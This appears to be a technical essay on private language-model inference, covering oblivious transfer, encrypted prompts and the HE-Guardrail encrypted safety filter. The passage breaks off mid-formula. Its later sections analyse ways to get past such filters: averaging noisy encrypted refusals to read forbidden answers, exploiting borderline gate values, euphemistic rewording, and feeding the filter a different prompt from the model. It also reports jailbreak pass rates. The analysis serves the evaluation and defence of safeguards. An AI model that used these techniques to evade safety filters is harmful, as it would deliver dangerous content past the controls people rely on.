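Rabin's lossy line and the dealer with two pads are ways to get oblivious transfer with only one provider in the conversation. The dealer's version is the easier one to imagine in practice. In 1999, Rivest, in *Unconditionally Secure Commitment and Oblivious Transfer Schemes Using Private Channels*, called such a dealer a trusted initialiser and adapted an earlier protocol by Charles Bennett and colleagues:

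1. The initialiser gives the provider two random pads, $r_0$ and $r_1$. It tosses a coin $d$ and gives the chemist $d$ and the pad $r_d$. It then leaves.
2. The chemist, who wants answer $c$, sends the provider $e = c \oplus d$.
3. The provider sends back $x_0 \oplus r_e$ and $x_1 \oplus r_{1-e}$.
4. The chemist uses $r_d$ to unmask the answer she wants.

Whichever answer she chooses, the provider masks it with the pad she has and the other answer with the pad she lacks. The provider sees only $e$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The initialiser finishes before she has thought of a question and can destroy its record of $d$.

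An internet API has no trusted initialiser. For every request, someone both sides trust would have to send each of them fresh pads privately. The provider can't do it, because it would know $d$ and could work out $c$ from $e$. An outside company could, but if it kept $d$ and passed it on, the provider would learn $c$ just as easily. The trusted initialiser therefore also relies on non-collusion, though for a much shorter time.

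Two parties connected by a noisy line can perform oblivious transfer without a third party. If the line loses half of its bits at random and the parties are honest but curious, they can transfer one message bit for every two bits sent, according to *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (Aghaee, Akhbari and Deppe, 2025). The best rate for most other noisy lines is unknown. These results don't help an API provider, because the internet is not noisy in this way.

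In *On (Im)possibility of Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels and Non-Signaling Correlations*, Aghaee, Deppe and Boche (2026) asked whether it would help parties on a shared noisy network to have devices whose outputs are correlated, possibly more strongly than quantum physics allows, but which cannot carry messages. They found that perfect oblivious transfer is impossible when all the parties share these correlations. Repeated use doesn't make the leak negligible either, because it helps the receiver tell apart the messages she was not meant to get. The result does not affect the older protocols that rely on noise alone.

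Oblivious transfer can also be possible if a cheat's storage is limited. Somebody broadcasts more random bits than a cheat could store, each side keeps a small sample, and the parties build the transfer from the bits their samples have in common. Limited storage is a poor assumption for a company that owns data centres. If the provider had an exabyte of storage (a billion gigabytes), a broadcast at 10 gigabits per second would take about 25 years to fill it.

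### Whether the organisations would stay separate

A second organisation that ran half of a language model would need the hardware and should have no strong reason to please the developer. Another cloud company has the hardware but may want the developer's business. A university or privacy charity might be more independent, but it would struggle to pay for the processors and links that carry gigabytes per token. The two-server gate on a fixed list is less demanding, since its second server only supplies random numbers and does simple arithmetic.

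The chemist can't check that the organisations stay separate. Two servers that follow the protocol but share their logs send her the same messages as two that don't, so she has to rely on contracts, audits and the organisations' reputations.

More participants would make collusion harder. In principle, a secret split among 63 participants can stay hidden from any 31 of them who collude. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests of private deep learning among 11 to 63 parties, all of them on 11 servers at Alibaba Cloud. That setup is sensible for measuring speed, but in real use a cloud company that hosted all the parties might be able to read every share, even if the parties did not collude.

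A court that obtained both shares of a prompt could read it. The best defence is deletion. Once one server has erased its share, nobody can learn anything about the prompt from the other share, however much computing power they have, a guarantee that computational encryption does not give. But a court could order both organisations to preserve their records, which would stop the deletion and allow a later demand for both shares of every prompt sent after the order. Placing the servers in different countries would probably make such orders slower to get, but not impossible.

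If the two organisations merged, the new company would receive both shares of every new prompt. It would then be a single provider, and the impossibility theorem would apply to it. Whether it could also read old prompts would depend on what each organisation had deleted.

The developer has its own secret to protect, the model's weights. FuseFSS treats them as public by default, which suits a model that anyone can download. In *Comet* (2025), the model's owner splits the weights into shares and places them on at least two servers, so no single server can read them. Similar ideas exist for stored answers. *A Random Server Model for Private Information Retrieval* (Gertner, Goldwasser and Malkin, 1997) uses auxiliary servers so that a database's owner does not have to hand out copies of it. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel studied protocols in which the owner spreads information about its secrets over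 many servers and the customer has to contact a minimum number of them.

Who holds the shares also affects who would want to collude. If the developer runs one of two servers, the other server's operator can't reconstruct the weights alone, but the developer risks nothing by asking that operator for its share of the chemist's prompt. If two outside organisations hold all the shares, they could reconstruct the weights as easily as the prompts, so the developer would have as much reason as the chemist to stop them from combining their shares.

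## What changes when security rests on hard problems

The impossibility theorem assumes that the user can search through every possible sequence of coin flips, which no real customer can do. Haitner explains in *Semi-Honest to Malicious Oblivious Transfer The Black-Box Way* that modern cryptography therefore aims for protocols that are "infeasible to break". The transcript of a conversation with one provider may still contain every permitted answer, but a customer with ordinary computing power can't extract them.

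### Oblivious transfer modulo 23

In 1989, Mihir Bellare and Silvio Micali published an oblivious transfer protocol in which searching for other coins means solving a well-known hard problem, the discrete logarithm. Raising 2 to a power and keeping the remainder after division by a prime is easy. Getting from the remainder back to the power is very slow when the numbers are large. With the prime 23, a short table is enough:

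| Power of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The eleventh power leaves 1 again and the sequence repeats, so only the remainder of a power after division by 11 matters.

The provider publishes the number $C = 13$. Imagine that the chemist has no table and doesn't know that 13 is $2^7$. She wants the caffeine answer:

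1. She picks a secret power, 3, and computes the caffeine key, $2^3 = 8$. She chooses the aspirin key so that the two keys multiply to 13. This gives 16, because $16 \times 8 = 128$, which leaves 13.
2. She sends the keys $(16, 8)$, and the provider checks their product.
3. The provider picks a random power for each answer and masks the answer with the matching key raised to that power. It sends the masked answer along with 2 raised to the same power.
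4. She raises the caffeine entry's power of 2 to her secret power, which gives her the mask.

Suppose the code for the aspirin answer is 6 and the code for the caffeine answer is 2:

| | Aspirin | Caffeine |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist's key | 16 | 8 |
| Provider's random power | 6 | 10 |
| Mask | $16^6 \to 4$ | $8^{10} \to 3$ |
| Provider sends | $2^6 \to 18$ and $6 \times 4 \to 1$ | $2^{10} \to 12$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$ |

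The chemist computes $12^3$, which leaves 3. This equals the provider's mask because both are $2^{30}$. She divides 6 by 3 and gets the answer, 2. To open the aspirin entry the same way, she would need the power that turns 2 into 16, which is 4. But if she knew both powers, 3 and 4, she would also know that 13 is $2^7$, which nobody has told her.

The provider can't tell which answer she wanted. Someone who wanted aspirin and picked the secret power 4 would have sent the same keys, $(16, 8)$. Each choice of answer leads to this pair with probability 1/11, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the provider.

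She has to check that $C$ is in the table. If the provider published 5, which is not in the table, the key for her chosen answer would be a power of 2 and the other key would not, so the provider could tell which answer she chose. She can check quickly by raising $C$ to the eleventh power, which gives 1 for 13 but 22 for 5.

With 23, the chemist can find the 4 by trying eleven powers. Real systems mostly use points on an elliptic curve, which can be combined in much the same way, and a commonly used curve has about $2^{256}$ points. The best published method for ordinary computers takes about $2^{128}$ steps, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. The provider relies on a slightly stronger assumption, called computational Diffie–Hellman, that nobody can calculate the missing mask even without finding the logarithm.

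### Unconditional privacy for one side

Bellare and Micali's protocol is consistent with the theorem because it protects only the user's choice against any amount of computing power. The answer the user did not choose stays hidden only while discrete logarithms remain hard to compute.

In *Secure Computation from One-Way Noisy Communication*, Agrawal, Ishai and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a different setting. The sender transmits over a noisy line and gets no reply, and the receiver should get exactly one of two messages, chosen at random. Earlier work showed that this is impossible against a receiver with unlimited computing power, essentially because such a receiver can't know less after receiving more of the transmission. Agrawal and colleagues therefore limit the receiver's computing power, give it a program it can't inspect, and restrict how often it can run that program.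 The protocol still has a small error. The sender can have unlimited computing power as long as it follows the protocol.

Using a language model involves more than choosing between two answers. Andrew Yao's general method from the 1980s builds on oblivious transfer to handle this. The provider writes its model and screening rule as a circuit of simple logical operations, then encrypts the circuit so that a user can run it only once and only with the right keys. Each bit of the prompt has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The chemist uses oblivious transfer to get the key that matches each bit of her prompt, which takes about 17,000 transfers for a 1,000-token prompt. She can then run the circuit on that prompt and no other. If the rule forbids the prompt, she gets a refusal, and the provider never finds out.

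This blind gate keeps queries private unconditionally, but the gate itself is only computationally secure. The model's weights reach the chemist's computer in encrypted form, and with unlimited computing power she could decrypt the circuit and run the model without its filter. A list of answers is safer in this respect, because if the provider leaves the nerve-agent entry off the list before encrypting it, nobody can recover that entry by breaking the encryption.

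These protocols must also withstand cheating. *Statistical Security in Two-Party Computation Revisited* shows that a commitment scheme and a fairly weak oblivious transfer, in which the receiver's privacy is unconditional apart from a negligible error, are enough to build general two-party computation that is unconditionally secure against one side. A commitment scheme lets a sender fix a hidden value now and reveal it later. Under the usual strict definition, four messages are enough to protect the provider from a user with unlimited computing power, but protecting the user from such a provider takes at least five, and an extra message adds a fraction of a second.

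Haitner used commitments to turn any oblivious transfer that is secure against honest-but-curious parties into one that also resists parties who cheat. In the main step, one party commits to its input and some random coins, and the other party sends more random coins. The first party then has to run the protocol on the two sets of coins combined, so it can't pick coins that suit it. But no commitment scheme over a noiseless channel can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. A user who wants unconditional privacy has to use a commitment that hides its contents from everyone forever, and someone with enough computing power can change the contents of such a commitment.

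### What the provider still has to send

Encryption does not shorten the transcript. A single transcript still determines every permitted answer, so it must contain as much information as all of those answers together. The counting argument behind this lower bound does not depend on the provider's security, so it still applies. For a large model, the bound can be as high as the size of the weights.

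Yao's method needs much more than that. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes a few hundred logical operations, and encrypting each operation takes about 32 bytes. At 70 billion multiplications per token, the provider would have to send several hundred terabytes for each token of the answer, and it can't reuse any of that data. So this kind of unconditional query privacy is possible in principle but unworkable for a chatbot.

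A fixed list requires sending much less data, because data sent before the first question also counts toward the bound. The provider can send an encrypted list once and help the customer open entries later. Partala credits Moni Naor and Benny Pinkas with studying such repeated queries, and Jan Camenisch, Gregory Neven and abhi shelat with practical versions. One version uses Chaum's RSA trick. The provider derives the pad for each entry from the entry's number and a secret exponent, and the customer has the provider apply that exponent without seeing which entry is being opened. For a million 1,000-token answers, the provider sends 2.1 gigabytes once, and each question then adds about half a kilobyte with 2,048-bit RSA. With Partala's two-part key, the provider had to send 4.25 gigabytes of new ciphertext for every question. However, the smaller transfers make the secrecy of the unopened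 entries computational.

If the user also accepts computational privacy, the two sides can exchange much less data. In 1997, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed that a single server can answer a hidden database query with far less communication than sending the whole database. The counting argument no longer applies, because the transcript now reveals the query to anyone with enough computing power.

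### Prompts that somebody can decrypt later

Most practical systems for running a model privately on one provider's machines rely on a hard problem for their security. The user encrypts her prompt, usually with homomorphic encryption, and the provider computes on the ciphertext. The messages are a manageable size, but the provider receives an encrypted copy of every prompt and can keep it indefinitely. If someone solves the underlying problem in 2045, the provider can read the prompts it kept from a hospital in 2026.

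The provider and the user lose different things when a hard problem becomes easy. With Bellare and Micali's protocol, a customer who kept her old transcripts could then read the answers she didn't buy. By that time the model would probably be obsolete, and the provider could protect new answers by changing its encryption. But a patient's diagnosis may still be sensitive decades later, and changing the encryption wouldn't protect a ciphertext that someone has already stored. When there is a choice, it is therefore better to give the unconditional protection to the user.

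Engineers already plan for attackers who store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that this threat is why new methods for agreeing encryption keys have spread faster than new methods for digital signatures. Replacing signatures is less urgent because an attacker who breaks a signature scheme in 2045 can't use that break to log in to a bank in 2026.

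### How safe the hard problems look in December 2026

Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two attacks on 1,024-bit RSA that need less computation than earlier ones, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring keys, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold cut in computation and says one forgery requires four billion queries, which would take about 46 days at a thousand queries a second.

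RSA keys of 1,024 bits were already weak. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a team at Cognition used its Devin coding system to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit number, in about three weeks with roughly $400,000 of computing. The AI sped up the engineering but did not change the mathematical method. The paper estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million, while a 2,048-bit key is still around $10^{11}$ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Another result that month, described in TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, makes it practical to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys without factoring and lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses.

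These findings matter for an encrypted list built on Chaum's trick only if the provider uses such a short key. Someone who factored the key could open the whole list. If the forgery attack worked on such a list, a customer would need four billion paid queries to steal one answer. Neither attack would reveal which answers earlier customers had bought.

Computing discrete logarithms is a separate problem from factoring, but a version of the same factoring method also computes discrete logarithms modulo a prime, so a 1,024-bit prime is also too short. Nobody has published a comparable method for well-chosen elliptic curves.

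Unpublished methods are now a real concern. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms, but they say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

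*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days earlier, American security agencies had said the discoveries affect some systems in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites. RSA and elliptic curves are the main methods that post-quantum standards replace, so it would be unwise to rule out a connection between the weaknesses and discrete logarithms, though the public statements don't settle whether there is one.

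A large quantum computer would solve both problems. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) gives a program that computes discrete logarithms on P-256, a standard elliptic curve, with a success rate of at least 99%, and proves limits on the resources the program needs. A complete run repeats the quantum step 4,714 times, and no existing quantum computer can run the program. But oblivious transfer doesn't have to use discrete logarithms. *Statistical Security in Two-Party Computation Revisited* also bases its protocols on problems about isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Some cryptographers hope these problems will resist quantum attack.

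Homomorphic encryption usually relies on the difficulty of Ring-LWE, a problem involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is far from practical. It would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest NIST standards. Anthropic found no better attacks for ordinary computers, though CIRG mentions separate, slightly faster ones that build on a result from OpenAI.

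The new attack becomes relatively stronger as the ring degree $n$, a measure of the size of the lattice's structured blocks, increases. Its running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, while cryptographers had expected exponential growth. Ryan gives the degrees in the standards as 256, 512 and 1,024. Homomorphic encryption often uses degrees from 4,096 to 65,536, so an improved version might threaten it sooner than the standards. That is a guess, since nobody has published a practical attack on either. If one did appear, the consequences would depend on which side relied on the assumption:

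| System | Hard problem | If somebody solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Micali's transfer | Discrete logarithm | Users can read answers they did not buy; past queries stay private |
| Encrypted list using Chaum's trick | Factoring | Users can open the whole list; past queries stay private |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually Ring-LWE | The provider can read every prompt it has stored |

### Proving that a hidden request is allowed

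A provider can give some customers a longer list than others, but if a customer's past reading limits what she may read next, the provider has to check each request. It can do this without seeing the request by asking for a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to prove knowledge of a secret without disclosing it.

The numbers from the oblivious transfer can also provide a proof. To ask for prompt $x$, the chemist picks a random power $r$ and sends the commitment $2^r \times 13^x$. For prompt 1 and $r = 9$, this is $6 \times 13 = 78$, which leaves 9. The provider can't tell what is inside, because every prompt has one random power that leads to 9:

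| Prompt in the commitment | 9 divided by $13^x$ | Random power $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (aspirin) | 9 | 5 |
| 1 (caffeine) | 6 | 9 |
| 2 (ibuprofen) | 4 | 2 |
| 3 (nerve agent) | 18 | 6 |

The chemist knows only the power in her own row. If she knew the powers in two rows, she could work out the logarithm of 13. She can prove that she asked about caffeine by showing that she knows which power of 2 gives 6, without revealing that it is 9. She picks a random number, 8, and sends $2^8$, which leaves 3 after division by 23. The provider replies with a random challenge, 2. She answers with $8 + 2 \times 9 = 26$, which leaves 4 after division by 11. The provider then checks that $2^4$ and $3 \times 6^2$ both leave 16 after division by 23. The random 8 masks her secret as a one-time pad would. If she could answer two different challenges after sending the same 3, she would have to know the secret.

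She wants to prove only that her prompt is number 0, 1 or 2, so she runs three of these proofs at once. For the rows where she doesn't know the power, she fakes a proof by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working out an opening number that fits. The three challenges have to add up to a number that the provider picks, so she has to do at least one proof honestly. The provider learns only that the prompt is on the permitted list. She could cheat by guessing the provider's number, which would work one time in eleven with these small numbers but has a negligible chance of working with the much larger numbers used in practice.

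In 2009, Scott Coull, Matthew Green and Susan Hohenberger used such proofs to control access to an oblivious database, whose operator doesn't see what its users read. Their rules can depend on a user's history. Suppose a customer may read about either of two chemicals but not both. She carries a credential, signed by the operator, that records her state, such as "has read about the first chemical". With each request she proves that the rule allows the requested entry given her state, and she receives a new credential with the updated state. She also reveals the old credential's serial number, so she can't reuse it. The operator learns that somebody with a valid credential made an allowed request, but not who she was, what she read or what she had read before.

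This requires someone to write the rule as a finite map of states and permitted steps. If permission depends on exactly which of 20 entries a customer has read, the map already has $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. The operator also has to know in advance what each entry contains. A free-form prompt has no entry number, so a rule about chatbot requests would have to be based on their wording.

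The chemist could in principle prove that a particular classifier gives her hidden prompt a low score. Allen and colleagues describe proofs that a computer ran a given program correctly, and checking one usually takes much less work than running the program. But a harmful prompt can also get a low score. If the classifier missed requests for "food flavorings", the chemist could produce a valid proof that such a request had passed. She would also need the classifier on her own computer to produce the proof, so she could try thousands of wordings in private before sending anything.

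### Matching that reveals content only past a threshold

In August 2021, Apple proposed a different arrangement for photographs. Before uploading a picture to iCloud, Apple's storage service, an iPhone would compute the picture's fingerprint and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. The result would be hidden from the phone. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to the picture, and Apple's server could open the voucher's outer layer only if the fingerprint was on the list.

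Even then, Apple could not see the picture until an account had about 30 matches. The key to the inner layer was split into shares, as in Ben-Or and colleagues' method, and each matching picture contributed one share. With a threshold of 30, the shares are points on a curve of degree 29 instead of a line. Below the threshold, Apple would learn nothing about the pictures, and dummy vouchers would blur the number of matches. Above it, staff could view reduced copies of the matching pictures only. The scheme is a delayed flag, so it still reveals something about what the user stores.

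Critics objected that a government could make Apple add other images to the list. Apple replied that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. It postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

The same cryptography could check prompts against a list of known texts, such as instructions people copy and paste to get past a model's safeguards, but changing one word would defeat an exact match. Apple's fingerprints were meant to survive small changes like resizing, but within weeks of the announcement researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. A fingerprint for the meaning of a text would have to tolerate much larger changes. It would need to match two requests for help making a nerve agent even if they shared no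 words, and distinguish both from a doctor's question about treating someone exposed to it.

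## Safety filters that run on encrypted prompts

A language model can often recognise a dangerous request phrased in new words, which a list of fingerprints can't do. Homomorphic encryption lets a provider run such a model on a prompt it can't read. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a blind gate for a complete chatbot model. The provider's server applies the gate to the answer while it is still encrypted, before sending it to the user, whereas in SealCall the user's own software acts on the verdict and can ignore it.

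### Arithmetic on numbers the server can't read

Most of these systems use an encryption scheme called CKKS, after the initials of its four inventors. A toy version shows the main idea. Suppose the chemist's secret key is 17 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. To encrypt 300, she picks a random number, 25, and a small random error, 1, and computes

$$300 + 1 - 25 \times 17 = -124,$$

which is 876 modulo 1,000. She sends the pair (25, 876). Anyone who knows the key can add $25 \times 17$ back to 876 and get 301, which is close enough to 300. If she encrypts 200 with the random number 40 and the error −2, she gets (40, 518).

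The server adds the two pairs without knowing either of the chemist's numbers and gets (65, 394). She decrypts this by computing $394 + 65 \times 17$, which leaves 499, the sum of her two numbers with an error of 1.

The server can also multiply encrypted numbers, but this takes more work. The product involves the square of the secret key, so the chemist has to send extra "evaluation keys" that let the server turn it back into an ordinary ciphertext. Multiplying also changes the scale. If 300 and 200 stand for 3.00 and 2.00, their product is 60,000, which the server has to divide by 100 to return to the original scale. Each division uses up part of the modulus. In HE-Guardrail, the server can do 17 multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the ciphertext through a slow operation called bootstrapping. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02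 seconds that each layer of the model needs per token.

The chemist's privacy is computational, meaning that it relies on the server having limited computing power. The server could try all 1,000 possible keys in the toy version, but a real key is a list of tens of thousands of numbers, which has too many possible values to try. The small errors also keep the server from finding the key with ordinary algebra. Recovering the key despite those errors is the Ring-LWE problem. A server with unlimited computing power could still read the prompt, because the evaluation keys depend on the secret key and the server could test every possible key against them.

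### From a score to a gate

A filter normally compares a score with a threshold. A server limited to addition and multiplication can compute only polynomials, which can't jump from "blocked" to "allowed" at a single point, so it has to approximate the jump with a steep curve.

One simple method is to replace $x$ with $(3x - x^3)/2$ several times. This pushes positive numbers up to 1 towards 1 and negative numbers down to −1 towards −1. If $s$ is the result, the gate is $g = (1 + s)/2$, which should be 1 for an allowed prompt and 0 for a forbidden one. Six rounds give these values:

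| Score minus threshold | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.037 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ after six rounds | 0.995 | 0.114 | −0.402 | −0.995 |
| Gate $g$ | 0.998 | 0.557 | 0.299 | 0.002 |

The result is nearly correct for scores far from the threshold, but scores close to it leave the gate partly open. HE-Guardrail applies three longer polynomials in succession, with degrees 15, 27 and 29. Together they equal one polynomial of degree 11,745, whose curve is much steeper, but a narrow range of scores remains undecided.

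The language model itself needs similar approximations, since it uses exponentials, square roots and division. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose the range for each polynomial from sample texts and added a safety margin, because an unusual prompt could produce numbers outside the sampled range. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes longer to compute.

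A request to HE-Guardrail goes through these steps:

1. The chemist's software encrypts her prompt and sends it to the server.
2. The server runs the language model and the filter on the encrypted prompt. The filter produces an encrypted score, and a high score means the prompt looks safe.
3. The server turns the score into the encrypted gate $g$.
4. For each token of the answer, the server has an encrypted list $Y$ with a 1 at the token the model chose and 0 everywhere else. It also has a list $R$ for the matching token of a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." It returns

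$$Z = gY + (1-g)R + (1-g)\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh random noise that the server keeps secret.

5. The chemist decrypts $Z$ and reads off the token with the largest value.

The server does the same work whether the filter allows or forbids the prompt. It generates up to 200 tokens even for a forbidden prompt and fills the unused part of the refusal with end-of-text markers.

The noise is there because $g$ is never exactly 0. Min and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, in which the model chose the first token, the refusal uses the fourth, and $g = 0.01$. Without noise, the chemist would decrypt

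$$(0.01,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.99).$$

She is supposed to see only the refusal, but the 0.01 also tells her which token the model chose. By doing this for every position, she could read the whole forbidden answer. With the noise (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), she gets about

$$(0.13,\ -0.08,\ 0.15,\ 0.94).$$

The refusal still has the largest value, but the second largest is now at the third token, which the model did not choose.

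Min and colleagues argue from this example but do not prove how much the noise hides. A calculation suggests that it hides too little if $g$ is as large as 0.01. Suppose the noise is spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15. The values for a chosen token and an unchosen one have distributions only 0.01/0.3, or about 3%, apart, so the chemist learns very little from one value. But she can send the same prompt repeatedly and get fresh noise each time. If the model always gives the same answer, averaging 10,000 replies would shrink the noise to less than a tenth of the 0.01, and she could identify the chosen token. To bring the distance down to one in a billion for a single value, $g$ would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

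A borderline score is worse. At $g = 0.3$, the model's token has a value of about 0.3 and the refusal about 0.7, while this noise moves each value by at most 0.105. The chemist would receive a refusal, but she could read the forbidden answer from the second-largest values in that single reply. She would first have to find a harmful prompt that scores almost exactly at the threshold, which may be hard with a steep polynomial, but she could tell from the decrypted values when she was getting close.

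### What three filters caught and missed

Min and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on two H200 graphics processors. They padded every input to 2,048 tokens and tested three existing filters:

- Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the prompt and judges whether it is safe.
- JBShield takes 4,096 numbers from the main model's last layer and checks whether they resemble those for harmful prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. It blocks a prompt only if both checks are positive.
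- GradSafe calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make it agree to the request. Unsafe prompts tend to call for similar changes.

The tests covered 2,215 attack prompts or conversations of six types, including handwritten jailbreaks, strings found by automated search, requests in other languages and attacks spread over several turns. An attack counted as successful if it passed the filter and a separate model classified the answer as harmful.

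| | No filter | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (average of six families) | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Attacks that passed the filter (average of six families) | – | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Multi-turn attacks that passed the filter | – | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Harmless prompts refused | – | 1.83% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

The encrypted filters gave the same verdict as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases. Nearly all the misses in the table would also have happened without encryption.

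A filter can lower the passing rate without lowering the success rate. JBShield blocked 23% of attacks on average across the attack families, but exactly as many attacks succeeded as with no filter. Every attack it blocked would have failed anyway, usually because the model itself would have refused the request. Of the 2,215 individual attacks, 297 succeeded with no filter. Llama Guard stopped 70 of those, GradSafe stopped three and JBShield stopped none.

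Llama Guard did best against the strings found by one automated search method, cutting their success rate from 13% to 2%. It stopped only one of the 98 multi-turn attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also refused the largest number of harmless prompts, 33 of 1,805. More than half of the 1,805 came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, but Llama Guard still refused 1.37% of the ordinary prompts.

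Changing about one verdict in 300 could matter more in everyday use than it did in these tests. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and an extra error rate of 0.3% would be six times that. The error rate in everyday use would probably be lower, because the approximations mostly affect prompts that score near the threshold, and few everyday prompts do.

A provider could put a better filter behind the same gate. The linear probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system looks suitable, because a server can calculate a weighted sum on encrypted data with little computation. A filter that reads the finished answer is harder to add. Min and colleagues left such filters out because running one after the model finishes would lengthen an already slow process. Without one, the gate could miss tricks like "food flavorings".

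### Hours for a short answer

None of the three filters added any delay, because each ran on the second processor or alongside the main model and finished long before the main model had generated its 200 tokens. This was due more to the slowness of the encrypted model than to the speed of the filters. Min and colleagues report only the added delay, but other work from 2026 gives total times for models of about the same size.

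A language model reads the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the reading stage for a 128-token prompt. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured both stages for prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted. In ordinary inference, a model with 8 billion weights in regular service takes an average of 11 milliseconds per token (*Beyond Pre-Training*, 2026), and the first token takes about 45 milliseconds, averaged over several models (*Bench360*, 2025).

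| System | Model | Processors | Reading the prompt | Each token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | – |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPU | – | 97 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
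| Ordinary inference | Various | Various | About 0.045 s | 0.011 s |

At these speeds, a 200-token answer takes about 2 to 5.5 hours, compared with a little over two seconds on an ordinary server, so encrypted generation is roughly 3,000 to 9,000 times slower. The comparison is approximate because the hardware and prompt lengths differ. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. The best two-server systems are faster, at around 10 seconds per token, but they need two organisations that do not collude.

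Better software has brought larger speedups than extra processors have. You and colleagues processed the prompt only 3.7 times as fast with eight processors as with one, because some steps have to wait for others and the processors spend time exchanging data. On one A100 processor, the same team ran the much smaller model BERT-base in 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system called THOR. Another improvement of that size would cut the time per token from 97 seconds to about four.

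Model size is another obstacle. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 20 systems that run language models entirely under CKKS, and the largest of those models had 8 billion weights. The models that worry providers most are far larger. Even for an 8-billion-weight model, Yu and colleagues need hundreds of gigabytes to store the weights in a form the server can combine with ciphertexts, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the original weights.

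The filters also need memory. Running Llama Guard separately takes about 140 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), which nearly fills the second processor's memory. GradSafe takes about 110 gibibytes because it stores intermediate results and works backwards through the model. JBShield takes about 5 because it uses numbers the main model has already computed.

Min and colleagues also found a way to run Llama Guard without extra memory for ciphertexts. Each ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, enough for 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens. They gave each request two of the 16 places, one for the main model and one for Llama Guard, so the server can handle eight screened requests at a time instead of 16 unscreened ones. But all the prompts in a ciphertext must use the same encryption key, so in practice they have to come from the same customer. That would suit a hospital processing a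 night's worth of records, but the chemist with a single question would leave most of the space empty.

### A user who breaks the protocol

Min and colleagues assume that a user may send any prompt but otherwise follows the protocol. A determined attacker has no reason to follow it, and the server can't read her ciphertexts to check whether she does.

Llama Guard and the main model each need an encrypted copy of the prompt in their own format. If the user's software prepares both copies, the user could send the main model a question about a nerve agent and send Llama Guard a question about aspirin. The server could prevent this by making both copies from a single ciphertext. JBShield and GradSafe avoid the problem because they work from the main model's calculations.

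She could also encrypt numbers that don't correspond to any text. The polynomials behave properly only within the ranges their designers chose, and the simple one above shows what can happen outside. A score of −2 ought to mean that a prompt is clearly forbidden, but

$$\frac{3 \times (-2) - (-2)^3}{2} = \frac{-6 + 8}{2} = 1,$$

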